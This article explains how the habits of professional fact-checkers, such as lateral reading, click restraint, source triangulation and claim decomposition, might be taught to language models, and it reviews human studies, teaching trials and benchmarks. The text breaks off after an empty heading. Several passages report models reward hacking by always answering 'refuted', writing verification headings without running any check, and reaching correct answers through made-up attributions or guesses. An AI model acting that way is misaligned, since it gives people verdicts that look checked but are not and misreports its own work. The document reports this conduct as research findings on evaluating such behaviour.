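# Teaching AI Models the Verification Habits of Professional Fact-Checkers

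## What fact-checkers do and how a model might learn it

Fact-checking means finding out whether a public statement is true and publishing the answer with the evidence for it. Magazines and newspapers have long employed people to check articles before publication, and since the 2000s a number of independent organisations have also checked claims that politicians and websites have already made public. Professional fact-checkers share a small set of habits, most of which concern sources and very few of which involve expert knowledge of the subject.

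Language models, the programs behind chatbots, often make factual statements, and people also use them to check other people's statements. This raises the questions of whether a model can learn fact-checkers' habits and whether the people who supervise models can apply the same habits to what the models write.

### One claim, checked

In an invented example, a reader sees the claim "Unemployment in Norland halved after the 2021 tax cut, according to the Norland Economic Institute" on the institute's website, next to a chart and a column of footnotes.

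Many readers would study the chart and the footnotes. This is vertical reading, which means staying on a page and judging it by its own content and appearance. A fact-checker leaves almost at once and searches for the institute's name. Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched professionals at work and named this habit in *Lateral Reading*. The top results will probably be the institute's own pages, so the checker scans the whole list before opening anything (click restraint) and picks, say, a newspaper profile of the institute. Suppose the profile reports that most of the institute's funding comes from an employers' federation that campaigned for the tax cut.

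The claim could still be true. *SIFT (The Four Moves)* (Caulfield, 2019), a short guide for students, points out that a Nobel prize-winning economist can be wrong about economics, and that a video on the benefits of milk isn't worthless just because the dairy industry paid for it. But readers need to know a source's expertise and agenda to interpret its claims. In the Norland case, the funding is a reason to want support from someone else.

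Source triangulation means checking a claim against sources that do not depend on one another. Three newspapers have run the story, but if they all worked from one press release, they count as a single source. An independent source here would be the national statistics office, which surveys households itself. In *The SIFT method*, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) warns of a worse variant called circular reporting, in which the originator of a falsehood later cites the outlets that repeated it as corroboration. The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), in *The commitments of the Code of Principles*, requires member organisations to check every key element of a claim against more than one named source, unless only one relevant source exists, and to prefer primary sources to secondary ones.

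"Every key element" presupposes that somebody has separated the elements. Claim decomposition does that, and the Norland sentence has at least four parts. With some invented figures, the check might come out like this:

| Part of the claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment halved | Statistics office: 8% in mid-2020, 4% at the end of 2022 | Supported |
| It halved after the tax cut | Same series: 6% in January 2021, when the cut took effect, so a fall of one third since then | Refuted |
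| The institute made the statement | The institute's press release | Supported |
| The tax cut caused the fall | Nothing that separates the cut from a recovery already under way | Not enough information |

A claim can imply a cause without stating it. Chen, Sriram and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims*, distinguished between the literal and implied questions a checker must answer. They hired annotators to work backwards from the published reasoning of PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, to the yes-or-no questions behind each ruling. A typical political claim yielded about two literal questions, which were clear from its wording, and one implied question, which took background knowledge or a sense of the speaker's point. A checker also can't reach a verdict just by counting the answers. In one of the paper's examples, President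 Biden's individual statistics were correct but covered different periods, and PolitiFact rated the claim half-true.

The attribution also needs checking. The press release does contain the statement, and a careless checker could stop there and mark the whole sentence "supported". Tracing the claim to its original source requires reading the report behind the press release. Suppose the report measures the fall from the 2020 peak, before the tax cut. Then somebody left out the starting date when the finding was put into the press release, and the newspapers repeated the claim without it.

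The evidence on the remaining question, the cause, is thin, so a fact-checker should stop there without a verdict. *OpenFC* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines the two inconclusive labels in a way consistent with most of the research. "Conflicting evidence" means credible and directly relevant evidence points both ways and nothing settles the matter, as would happen if two sound studies of the tax cut disagreed. "Not enough information" means the evidence found cannot justify any other label, and it does not imply that the claim is false.

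### What a language model is, and how it searches

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on examples instead of writing its rules by hand. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they expose the program to an enormous number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers, called weights or parameters, whenever it makes mistakes. After this first stage, called pre-training, the model can continue almost any passage plausibly. When a user asks it about Norland without providing any other information, it produces the kind of sentence that its training text makes likely. That sentence may be accurate if many people wrote accurately about Norland, and may be fluent but made up if they did not.

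A model cannot open a web page on its own, so developers connect it to software that accepts a few commands. *The Synthetic Web* (2026), a test in which models answer questions about an artificial internet, provides a search command that returns ten results, each with a title, a snippet and a domain, and a second command that returns the full text of one article. The model writes a command, the software runs it and adds the result to the model's text, and the model continues from there, for up to 100 rounds. A model can show fact-checkers' habits in how it uses these commands. One that searches for an institute's name before relying on the institute's page is reading laterally, at least in outward form, while one that opens whichever result is listed first is not showing click restraint.

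Further training can change what a model does inside the loop. Fine-tuning trains the model on examples of the desired behaviour, perhaps a few thousand written-out checks with every query and conclusion included, until it tends to produce similar checks. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score attempts, not written-out checks. For example, the model might try the Norland claim eight times, with a program giving a point to each attempt that ends in the right verdict. The training then makes the steps in the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

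What the model learns then depends on how it is scored. If most of the training claims are false, a model can earn most of the points by answering "refuted" without opening a single page. This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Researchers guard against such narrow learning with out-of-distribution tests, which use kinds of claims that were not in the training data. For example, a model trained on political claims might be tested on scientific ones.

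### Three routes

The easiest way to give a model the habits is to write them down. A developer can put them into the instructions that precede every question ("find out who funds a source before relying on it"), or can build a pipeline, a fixed sequence of steps that models or tools carry out. For the Norland claim, a pipeline might split the sentence into its four parts, run a search for each, select the most relevant passages, ask a model to judge them, and apply mechanical rules to the judgement. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) built a system with such rules in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* One rule accepts "supported" only if the judging model has also marked at least one passage as supporting the claim, with a confidence of 0.6 or more. Otherwise the answer becomes "not enough information". A programmer can therefore make a system withhold a verdict even if the model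 lacks that habit.

Instructions are weaker than pipelines in one respect, because nothing forces the model to follow them. Yin (2026), in *Verification Behavior Across Five Qwen2.5-Instruct Checkpoints*, gave small open models a seven-step verification protocol and some flawed reports to assess. At sizes from 3 to 32 billion parameters, all 60 responses contained the expected section headings, but only one contained an actual diagnostic check. Without the protocol, one of 60 responses did. Yin's criterion was strict (a shrewd criticism of the report did not count unless the model also ran a check), the study used only three tasks, and the models date from 2024. The result is still a good reason not to treat the right headings as proof that a model checked the report.

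The alternative is to train the model in these habits, so that it chooses its own next step instead of following a script. Wang and colleagues trained a verifier this way and call the learned rule a verification policy. Given the claim, the evidence so far and the number of searches left, the model chooses whether to reason, search, open a page or stop with a verdict. Such a policy could drop a line of inquiry that a pipeline would follow to the end, but it is harder to inspect because the procedure is stored in the model's weights.

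The remaining route leaves the model unchanged and gives the habits to the people overseeing it through an oversight protocol, which is a fixed procedure for checking what an AI system produces. The person doing the checking may have AI help. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (Zhang, Smucker and Clarke, 2026) describes a shared task for systems that help a reader with lateral reading and issue no true-or-false label. For each of 30 news articles, a system writes ten questions worth investigating and a 250-word report with references. Human assessors had written their own questions beforehand and weighted them by importance. For an article about the games company Epic suing Apple, one of the questions in the top category was what *The Verge*, the site that published it, is. A system of this kind would suggest that the Norland reader ask who funds the institute,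 provide an answer with its source, and leave the judgement to the reader. The same method works on a chatbot's answer, though that may have no publisher to investigate, only whatever sources it cites.

### Verdict, procedure and habit

On any of these routes, success can mean that a model reaches the right verdict, that it follows a sound procedure, or that it applies that procedure to its own statements without being prompted. Conflating these three meanings causes a good deal of confusion in the research.

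A correct verdict is weak evidence that a model followed a sound procedure. *Where Search Agents Go Off the Rails* (Jeon, Yoo and Lee, 2026) examined the steps a search-trained model took on questions that require several facts in sequence, with people evaluating 500 attempts on each of three test sets. Among the attempts that reached the correct answer, 80.4% were free of errors on one set, 56.3% on another and 44.9% on the third. On the third set, most of the correct answers therefore relied on at least one bad step, often a claim that the model had attributed to an irrelevant document or made up. *Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, 2026) tested a model that had to draw a conclusion from a small table with one crucial value missing, which it could look up with a single command. In 21 of 64 cases the model answered without the evidence it needed, and 11 of those 21 answers happened to be right.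 The tasks are artificial, and Bronder arranged the hidden values so that a guess would sometimes succeed, so the proportion of correct guesses means little. But in any task, a score based only on verdicts cannot distinguish lucky guesses from answers based on evidence.

A system can also find the right evidence, interpret it correctly and still publish the wrong verdict. Pavlíček and colleagues describe a claim that Labor Day, the American holiday, is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. Their system found the sentence that contradicts this, and the judging model correctly reasoned that the claim was refuted, but then wrote "supported" in the verdict field. Because no passage backed that verdict, a rule changed it to "not enough information".

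Training on verdicts alone does little to close the gap because, as Wang and colleagues point out, two attempts that reach the same answer earn the same credit however they got there. Such training can even widen the gap. In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) swapped the labels "high trust" and "low trust" on pieces of evidence without changing the text. In their main test of an 8-billion-parameter model, the swap changed 10.5% of confident verdicts before reinforcement learning and 15.0% after it. Accuracy barely moved (67.0% against 65.1%), so tracking it alone would not have revealed the increase. Most of the changes were to or from "not enough information", and a cautious editor might defend some of those.

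A model that checks the Norland claim correctly when asked may, a minute later, make an equally poorly supported claim of its own. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted identical errors in models' own output and in text presented as someone else's, and found that models often corrected the error only when it was presented as someone else's. According to the summary in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), the rate of this blind spot averaged 64.5% across fourteen open models. Adding the single word "Wait" after the error cut that rate by 89.3%, so the models had the ability to correct their own errors but were not using it.

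Some models do check their own work. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) reports that ten agents, models that work through a computer's command line, tried to verify their finished work 99.53% of the time, but many errors survived the checking. Running a program to see if it works comes more naturally than looking up a claim one has just written about unemployment, and a model that does the first won't necessarily do the second.

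### Reading the scores

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the reference answer. It overstates how well a system performs when one label is much more common than the others. On a test with 80 refuted claims and 20 supported ones, a system that answers "refuted" every time has an accuracy of 80%.

Macro-F1 exposes the trick. For each label, precision is the share of the system's uses of that label that were right, and recall is the share of the claims deserving the label that got it. F1 combines the two:

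$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

For "refuted", the lazy system has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.89. For "supported", its F1 is 0 because it never identifies a supported claim. Macro-F1 is the plain average over the labels, 0.44. Real systems show a smaller gap between accuracy and macro-F1. Wang and colleagues report 70.39% accuracy and 63.30% macro-F1 for theirs, averaged over six benchmarks. Neither number measures how a system reached its label. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) describes a stricter score, which gives credit only when the label is right and the system has also identified at least one correct piece of evidence. This denies credit to a system that only guesses, but not to one that cites a good sentence and reasons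 badly from it.

The reference answers come from judges, usually human, and judges disagree. Inter-rater agreement measures how often independent judges give the same label, corrected for the agreement that chance alone would produce. The commonest version for two judges is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, so a kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Correcting for chance can reverse a ranking. Yin had two AI raters label the responses to two sets of tasks, with different labels for each set. On tasks that withheld necessary information, the raters agreed 86.3% of the time and kappa was 0.796. On tasks that supplied enough information, they agreed 97.3% of the time, but kappa was only 0.624. Nearly all the responses to those tasks fell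 into one category, so two raters labelling at random in the same proportions would have agreed on about 93% of them.

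## Studies of people: what experts do and whether it can be taught

The terms lateral reading and click restraint come from a study of 45 people who talked about what they were doing as they used a laptop. Wineburg and McGrew recruited ten fact-checkers from well-regarded news and political fact-checking organisations, ten university historians and 25 first-year Stanford students. They included historians because historians also judge sources for a living, though mostly on paper. The students were unusually able, since Stanford rejected 95% of its applicants in 2016.

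Each participant worked through six tasks in about 45 minutes, with a researcher watching. The websites were live, and participants could click links, open tabs or leave a site. The researchers repeatedly told them to do whatever they would normally do. The time limits were tight, usually five minutes for a site or a search, because people rarely spend even that long on a web page. Two coders graded the conclusions against a separate rubric for each task. They agreed 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.90, on the quarter of the data used to test their reliability.

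### Three tasks on live websites

Wineburg and McGrew report three of the tasks in detail. In the first, participants compared articles about bullying on the websites of two organisations with similar names, the American Academy of Pediatrics and the American College of Pediatricians. The Academy has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The College has perhaps 200 to 500 members and broke away from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. Its article advises schools not to treat any group of pupils as especially at risk of bullying, although several studies have found that gay pupils are at higher risk.

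A description of a site earned two points if it was specific and correct, one if it was vague and none if it was wrong. All ten fact-checkers got full marks on both sites and judged the Academy more reliable. Five of the historians would not commit to either, and 60% of the students chose the College.

The second task used an article on minimumwage.com, which argued that raising wages in the United States as Denmark had would make food more expensive and jobs scarcer. The site's "About" page describes its parent, the Employment Policies Institute, as a nonprofit research organisation. Neither that site nor the institute's discloses that both are the work of Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels. Participants scored 0 if they judged the site by its surface features and 4 if they traced it to the firm. Those who had not reached the institute's website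 after five minutes got a hint that someone else was paying for minimumwage.com, and up to three more minutes to find out who.

In the third task, participants first read a printed news item about nine California school students who had sued over teacher tenure. They learned that the legal bill exceeded a million dollars and had five minutes to find out who paid it. The answer was David Welch, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur. To earn the full 4 points, participants had to find his name in a well-established source and confirm it in a second one.

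| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| College's site, mean score (0–2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Academy's site, mean score (0–2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Time before leaving the College's page | 32 s | 88 s | 100 s |
| minimumwage.com, mean score before the hint (0–4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Time to find the site's parent institute | 51 s | 3 min 40 s | 5 min 18 s |
| Lawsuit, mean score (0–4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
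| Time to name the lawsuit's backer | 2 min 8 s | 2 min 1 s | 1 min 42 s |

The times for leaving the College's page flatter the slower groups, because two historians and nine students never left it.

Wineburg and McGrew describe how one fact-checker, Checker A, approached the minimum-wage task. She glanced at the article for six seconds and clicked "About", where she found the institute's name. She opened the institute's website in a new tab, spent three seconds on the home page and went to "About Us", where she found a bland sentence about studying public policy. "This is profoundly not helpful," she said. A little over 30 seconds into the task, she opened another tab and searched for the institute by name. She skipped the first four results and chose an entry on SourceWatch, a website about public relations and front groups. The entry described the institute as one of several fronts set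 up by a PR firm, and quoted a *New York Times* reporter who had visited the address and seen no evidence of an institute office.

She then checked the quotation. At 1 minute 27 seconds she followed SourceWatch's citation to a National Public Radio story and searched the page for the institute's name instead of reading the story. Checker A confirmed that the quotation was real, but this was not strictly triangulation, because SourceWatch had taken the quotation from the same story. She had her answer after just over two minutes, and only then went back to minimumwage.com. The fact-checkers as a group visited an average of six sites before reaching a conclusion.

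The lawsuit task shows that fact-checkers don't always work faster. The students were quickest to find Welch's name, but many took it from whichever site they happened to open. One student found it in 34 seconds on a campaign site run by a teachers' union and didn't comment on who ran it. Checker D needed 50 seconds. She spent nearly 20 of them reading the search results, skipped the links to Welch's own organisation and the union, and opened Wikipedia and three news reports. Both people named the right man, so a test that scored only their answers would have rated them equally.

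### Why the historians did badly

Historians check who wrote a document, when and why, so they might have been expected to do well. Most of them applied that training to the features of the page that its publisher controlled. Seven of the ten commented on the references at the foot of the College's article, and several said that the references made them trust it more. Six of the ten references were to refereed journals. The others led to an online dictionary, two Yahoo News blogs and an advocacy group. But even a flawless list would have shown only that the writer could compile one, and nobody needed to misquote a journal to make the article misleading. The College's name, its logo, its .org address and the "M.D." after the author's name also impressed the historians. Many students relied on similar features, and one thought the .org address might mean that a government agency had subsidised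 the site. (Language models are also vulnerable to surface features, as later experiments on judging sources show.)

Some historians had the right idea but could not carry it out. A minute into the minimum-wage task, Historian K opened a new tab to investigate the site, as a lateral reader would. She typed "minimum wage.com", with a space in the name and without quotation marks or extra terms such as "funding". The search returned a full page of results from the organisation she was trying to investigate. She added "conservative?" and got another useless page, then went back to the site and began examining its research section.

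Historian N failed the lawsuit task because he went looking for the primary source, a habit that serves historians well elsewhere. He spent nearly three minutes reading the original court brief, which never mentions Welch. Fact-checkers also prefer primary sources when they want to know what a document says or what a statistics office measured, but the court brief was the wrong primary source for finding out who had paid for the lawsuit.

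Two historians left both unfamiliar pages within about half a minute and read much as the fact-checkers did, so some people evidently pick up these habits without working as fact-checkers.

### What the browser tasks leave out

Ten fact-checkers is a small sample, and Wineburg and McGrew acknowledge that a group two or three times as large might have produced different results. The choice of tasks is a more serious limit because it favours people who investigate sponsors. Two of the three tasks centred on an organisation whose name or website gave little hint of its agenda, and in the minimum-wage task only people who found the hidden sponsor could get the top mark.

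Participants also didn't have to find out whether the article's claim was true. They could score 4 out of 4 on minimumwage.com without learning anything about food prices or jobs in Denmark. In the invented Norland example, a participant would earn full marks for discovering the employers' federation behind the institute, even without reaching the statistics office. The study is good evidence that fact-checkers judge unfamiliar sources better than other well-educated people do, but much weaker evidence about how well they judge claims.

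*Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) cites ethnographic research by Lucas Graves, who divided fact-checking into five steps: choosing the claims, contacting the person who made them, tracing where false claims came from, dealing with experts, and showing readers the evidence. Wineburg and McGrew's tasks cover only part of the third step. The researchers had already chosen the pages, the time limit ruled out a telephone call, and participants did not have to write up their reasoning for an editor or for readers.

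The missing steps can change a verdict. A fact-checker working on the Norland claim could ask the institute which starting date it had used, and might learn in one email that the report measured the fall from the 2020 peak. A labour economist could point out that unemployment was already falling before the tax cut. An editor could notice that the draft counts the newspaper stories as independent sources. Even with all these steps, professionals do not always reach the same verdict, which matters when their verdicts serve as reference answers for AI systems. A model that can only search and open pages can imitate what the participants did on the laptop, but it cannot contact the institute.

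### Teaching the habits at school and university

Several groups have taught the habits to students to test whether they work without years of newsroom experience. If they don't, there is little point in writing them into a curriculum or a model's instructions.

The Stanford team turned lateral reading into six lessons and tested them in an urban school district in the American Midwest in spring 2019. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021) compared 271 high-school students who took the lessons over three months with 228 who took only the usual government course. Education Week (2020) reported that the researchers had randomly assigned half of the six schools to the lessons. Random assignment is a strength, but with only three schools in each group, one unusually good school could shift the result.

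One lesson compared vertical and lateral reading. According to the lesson plan that Wineburg and colleagues published, the teacher first judges the Against Malaria Foundation's website by its own features. Its .com address, plain design, simple bullet points and prominent requests for money might make students suspicious. The students then leave the site and find that GiveWell, an organisation that rates charities, considers the foundation highly cost-effective. The class then considers a social media post by Joseph Mercola, a physician with more than 280,000 followers. Students learn from outside sources that the US Food and Drug Administration had warned him and his company about illegal claims for their products. The examples complement each other because surface features make the foundation seem less trustworthy than it is and Mercola seem more so, which means that students who distrust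 everything will misjudge the foundation.

*It doesn't take long to learn how to spot misinformation online* (Andrews, 2022), an article for Stanford's own education school, reports that students who took the lessons scored twice as high at the end of the semester as they had before, but still earned only half of the possible points. The test used new material but kept the same kinds of trap. For example, students evaluated a climate-change website run by an organisation with fossil-fuel sponsors before the lessons, and a different climate-change website with the same kind of sponsor afterwards. The gains therefore carried over to pages the students had not seen, but the test does not show whether they would carry over to a different kind of problem.

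Brodsky and colleagues tested whether fact-checking can be taught in a study of 230 first-year students at a large public university in the north-eastern United States that admits almost everyone who applies. Four instructors each taught the same civics course both with and without fact-checking lessons, so that differences between teachers would not explain the result. The lessons took up six class sessions and included three homework assignments. Students learned to look for trusted coverage of a claim, to find the original version of a picture or article, and to investigate the source.

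Before and after the lessons, students judged four online items and explained their reasoning. A response scored 1 if the student only reacted to the content, 2 if they expressed an intention to investigate, 3 if they searched elsewhere but reached the wrong conclusion, and 4 if they searched elsewhere and reached the right one. Both groups began at about 1.2. Afterwards, the students who had taken the lessons averaged 2.22 and the others 1.15. A rough calculation from these means and their spreads gives a difference of about one and a half standard deviations, which is very large for an educational trial.

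Part of that difference comes from the rubric, which did not allow a score above 2 for students who correctly trusted or distrusted an item without searching. Students in the ordinary course had no reason to describe their searches, so they scored near the bottom of the scale even when their verdicts were right. When success required both searching and being right, students who had taken the lessons succeeded on an average of 1.07 of the four items, compared with 0.03 for the others. Even after six sessions, 39% of the students who had taken the lessons did not succeed on any item.

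Success also varied by item type. Among students who had taken the lessons, 43.7% got top marks on the fake-news item, 28.7% on the photograph and 24.3% on the medical story. Only 14.2% did so on the item about sourcing evidence, which used either a campaign group's claim about gun owners or a National Mining Association video about coal. This item was the most like minimumwage.com, since it involved an organisation making a plausible case for its own interests. It was also marked the most leniently, with three of the five possible trust ratings counted as correct. Students may be more likely to remember to check a sensational headline than a sober video from a trade association.

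The students were poor judges of their own habits. Before the lessons, they said they used lateral reading between "sometimes" and "often", but only 7% of them searched and reached the right conclusion on at least one item. Students who later succeeded on at least one item had not reported more lateral reading beforehand than those who succeeded on none. This suggests that self-reports are weak evidence of whether a person, or a model, checks sources.

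### Averages across studies, and what remains after two weeks

Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner (2025), in *Judging a text by its author*, combined 64 controlled studies with 17,120 participants in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. All of the studies tried to teach people to judge sources, though only 14 of them taught lateral reading. The others used older methods such as historians' document analysis. The summary measure, Hedges' g, is the difference between the average scores of the two groups in units of standard deviation, with a correction for small samples:

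$$g \approx \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{taught}} - \bar{x}_{\text{control}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

The average effect across all the methods was g = 0.42. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical person who was taught would outscore about 66% of those who were not. Lateral reading had the highest average effect, 0.55, which raises that figure to about 71%. Its lead over the other methods combined is uncertain (p = 0.093). Fendt and colleagues count the lead as statistically significant only because they set their threshold at 0.10 instead of the usual 0.05.

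The results varied widely. The 95% prediction interval for a new study of lateral reading runs from −0.34 to 1.44, so a school that adopts such a course could reasonably expect anything from a slight setback to a very large gain. Course length seems to account for some of this variation, as each extra 100 minutes of teaching was associated with an increase of about 0.10 in the effect of lateral reading courses.

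Fendt and colleagues think unpublished failures are unlikely to have distorted the average, but one of their own checks gives reason to doubt this. About 51% of the effects they collected were statistically significant, while their model estimated that only 16% of all the tests conducted would have been. A gap like this would be expected if significant results were more likely to be published. Another of their corrections lowers the overall effect from 0.42 to 0.36.

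The size of the effect also depends on what researchers measured. Across all the teaching methods, g was 0.51 for search behaviour and 0.29 for judgements of whether a source was credible. Some studies combine the two measures. *Instruction Increases Canadian Students’ Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies*, by Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, which tested a Canadian school curriculum with 2,278 students, is an example given by Fendt and colleagues. In such studies, someone who reached the right conclusion without using the strategy could receive the lowest possible score.

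Few of the 64 studies tested people again after a delay. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* reports a 2026 German trial that did, with a nationally representative sample of 2,666 adults. One group learned to investigate news outlets by reading laterally, another learned to search for the specific claim, and a control group learned neither. Both kinds of instruction slightly improved people's ability to tell good information from bad, though some of the improvements were too small to distinguish from zero. Two weeks later, all three groups scored higher than they had at the start, and the trained groups no longer differed detectably from the control group.

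This doesn't necessarily mean that people forgot what they had learned, since the gap narrowed partly because the control group improved. Repeating the test may have taught everyone something. Still, an advantage over the control group that disappears within two weeks gives little reason to expect a lasting habit. Longer courses may do better, but Brodsky and colleagues gave their final test about two weeks after the last practice sessions and did not follow the students further.

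### When searching makes things worse

All these lessons assume that leaving the page leads to better information. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues tested that assumption in five experiments (*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, 2023). People who searched online to evaluate false news articles became more likely to believe them. This happened mainly among people whose searches returned low-quality results.

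Historian K, for example, searched using the site's own wording and got a page of the site's own material. A new false story often has distinctive names and phrases that few reliable outlets have yet repeated, so searching for them turns up other versions of the same story. These results look like confirmation to someone who counts them without checking where they came from. The EBU warns about this kind of circular reporting.

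Searching can help where reliable coverage is plentiful. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated misleading videos about the pandemic, searched the internet and rated the videos again. The videos' average credibility rating fell from 2.2 to 1.9. Health agencies and newspapers had published a great deal about COVID-19 by then, which probably explains much of the difference from Aslett and colleagues' result. The German trial, in which participants received instruction before searching, found no evidence that either method backfired.

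The risk is therefore greatest when a story is new or obscure, and the searcher borrows its wording and doesn't check who is behind the results. Better search terms address the borrowed wording, and click restraint addresses the failure to check sources. If no reliable source has covered the story yet, the proper verdict is "not enough information", even if many pages repeat the story.

### Do the habits cause the performance?

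Wineburg and McGrew's comparison cannot isolate the effect of fact-checkers' habits, because fact-checkers differ from historians in many other ways. They know which way outlets lean, how companies push pages up the search rankings, and how to open four tabs without losing track of the search results. They can also lose their jobs over mistakes. Perhaps leaving a page early comes naturally to people with this knowledge, and the knowledge explains most of their success.

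The teaching trials are better evidence because the researchers decided who got the lessons. Students with no newsroom experience improved after a few hours, so the habits are unlikely to be merely a mark of expertise. But the lessons taught facts as well as habits. Students in the Midwestern district also learned that anyone can register a .org address and that a site can use clever keywords to rank high in search results. The German trial, which had some of the smallest gains, comes closest to separating one habit from another. On average, lateral reading lowered trust in untrustworthy sources, while searching for the claim raised trust in trustworthy ones. That pattern is difficult to explain if the instruction merely made people more careful.

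The gap between 0.51 for search behaviour and 0.29 for credibility judgements also suggests that people who learn to search change their searches more than they improve their judgements, although the two figures come from partly different studies. Brodsky and colleagues' rubric included a separate score for students who searched elsewhere but still got the answer wrong, and Historian K had the right habit but no useful search terms. Most plausibly, the habits cause part of the performance, and the rest depends on knowing how to search and recognising a good source.

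A language model has read about thousands of organisations and is unlikely to mistype a web address, so it may already have much of what Historian K lacked. If so, teaching the habits could help a model more than it helps a student. But the students in the civics course also had relevant knowledge before the lessons. They answered 74% of the questions on a media literacy test correctly, yet hardly any of them left the page to check.

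## Benchmarks for automated fact verification

A fact-checking benchmark is a fixed test that lets researchers compare systems. It consists of a set of claims, the evidence a system may use, a reference verdict for each claim (the gold label), and a rule for scoring the system's answers. The choice of evidence largely determines which fact-checking habits can affect the score. Suppose a benchmark supplied the Norland institute's press release, and the system had to judge whether it supported the statement that unemployment had halved. The correct answer would be "yes", and the system would not score higher by finding out who funds the institute.

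| Benchmark | Evidence the system may use | Habits that can raise the score | Habits that cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, SciFact | A closed collection that the system can assume is reliable | Searching, combining passages | Lateral reading, judging sources |
| AVeriTeC | Web pages | Splitting a claim into questions, searching well | Judging sources, unless a reference question asks about one |
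| LLM-AggreFact | One document supplied with the claim | Splitting a claim, close reading | Anything that requires leaving the document |
| DRAGUN | A stored collection of web pages | Asking who is behind an article and finding out | Reaching a verdict, citing sources accurately |

Smaller tests concentrate on one skill, such as the SMeL Test for judging sources and QuanTemp++ for numerical claims.

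### Closed collections

FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification), released in 2018, set the pattern for later benchmarks. It contains more than 185,000 claims that people wrote using Wikipedia and then checked against it (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025, *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*). A system searches Wikipedia for relevant sentences, then labels each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". For example, a system can refute the claim that Telemundo is an English-language television network by finding that it broadcasts in Spanish.

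FEVER's claim writers produced false claims by altering true sentences, so contradicting evidence was almost always available. The wording of some claims also revealed the correct verdict. Saju and colleagues note that models trained on FEVER are often influenced by how a claim is phrased.

SciFact, from 2020, applies the same design to science, with 1,409 expert-written claims and 5,183 research abstracts. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov et al., 2026) tested nine systems on SciFact and three other benchmarks. The best system on SciFact had a macro-F1 of 0.70 there, but only 0.31 on ClimateCheck, which uses climate claims from social media. The most accurate system on ClimateCheck, at 61.8%, saw no evidence and had learned to predict the label from the claim alone.

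Giving systems the reference evidence instead of making them search for it raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points. The systems compared ranged from simple word-frequency methods to the top two entries in a 2025 fact-checking contest that allowed only open models on modest hardware. Their scores are therefore a poor guide to what the strongest models of late 2026 can do, but they do show that a good result on one benchmark does little to predict results on another.

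### Claims from the open web

*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) contains 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations, rather than invented ones. For each claim, one annotator read the published fact-check, extracted the claim and added any missing context, such as the country and date needed to check "We have 21 million unemployed". A second annotator rewrote the fact-checker's reasoning as questions and answers, with about 2.6 questions per claim and a web source for each answer. A third reached a verdict from only the claim and those questions and answers. If the second and third annotators disagreed, new annotators repeated both steps, and the researchers dropped the claim if the disagreement persisted.

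A correct verdict earns credit only if the system's questions and answers are close enough to the reference ones. The original score measured closeness by matching words, which worked badly. When a second team of annotators redid 100 claims, their questions and answers matched the first team's with an average score of 0.22, below the recommended pass mark of 0.25. One annotator asked where South Africa ranked in Africa for alcohol consumption, and another asked for its average consumption in litres. Both questions were sensible, but word matching could give a system a low score for asking one when the reference contained the other.

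The organisers of the 2025 AVeriTeC contest therefore switched to a language model as judge. As *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025) explains, the judge breaks evidence into individual facts and measures how many of the reference facts the system has covered. Ullrich and Drchal (2025) report in *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* that their system won with a score of 0.33, meaning that it reached the right verdict with adequate evidence on about a third of the claims. The organisers' baseline scored 0.20, but under the old word-matching score it would have come first, with 0.50 against the winner's 0.41.

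These appear to be the latest official results for text claims, since the next contest, described in *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026), combined text with images. The rules required open models, a single graphics card with 23 gigabytes of memory and an average of no more than a minute per claim, and the winning system used a model with only 14 billion parameters, so the results don't show how well the best current models perform.

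Scores for the verdict alone are much higher. *ClaimCheck* (2025) lists 75.2% accuracy on AVeriTeC's development set for HerO, a system built on a 70-billion-parameter model, and 53.2% for GPT-4o without evidence. But 61.0% of the claims in that set are refuted, so a program that always answered "refuted" would have beaten GPT-4o. HerO's successor scored 0.27 in the 2025 contest, where the score also depended on evidence. It faced different claims and tighter hardware limits, so the scoring rule explains only part of the drop.

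AVeriTeC also tests whether a system can generate good search terms, which Historian K struggled to do. Schlichtkrull and colleagues examined 20 claims by hand and found that their baseline's searches returned useful evidence for nine. Searching with the human annotators' questions would have found the right evidence for 16.

### Checking text against a supplied document

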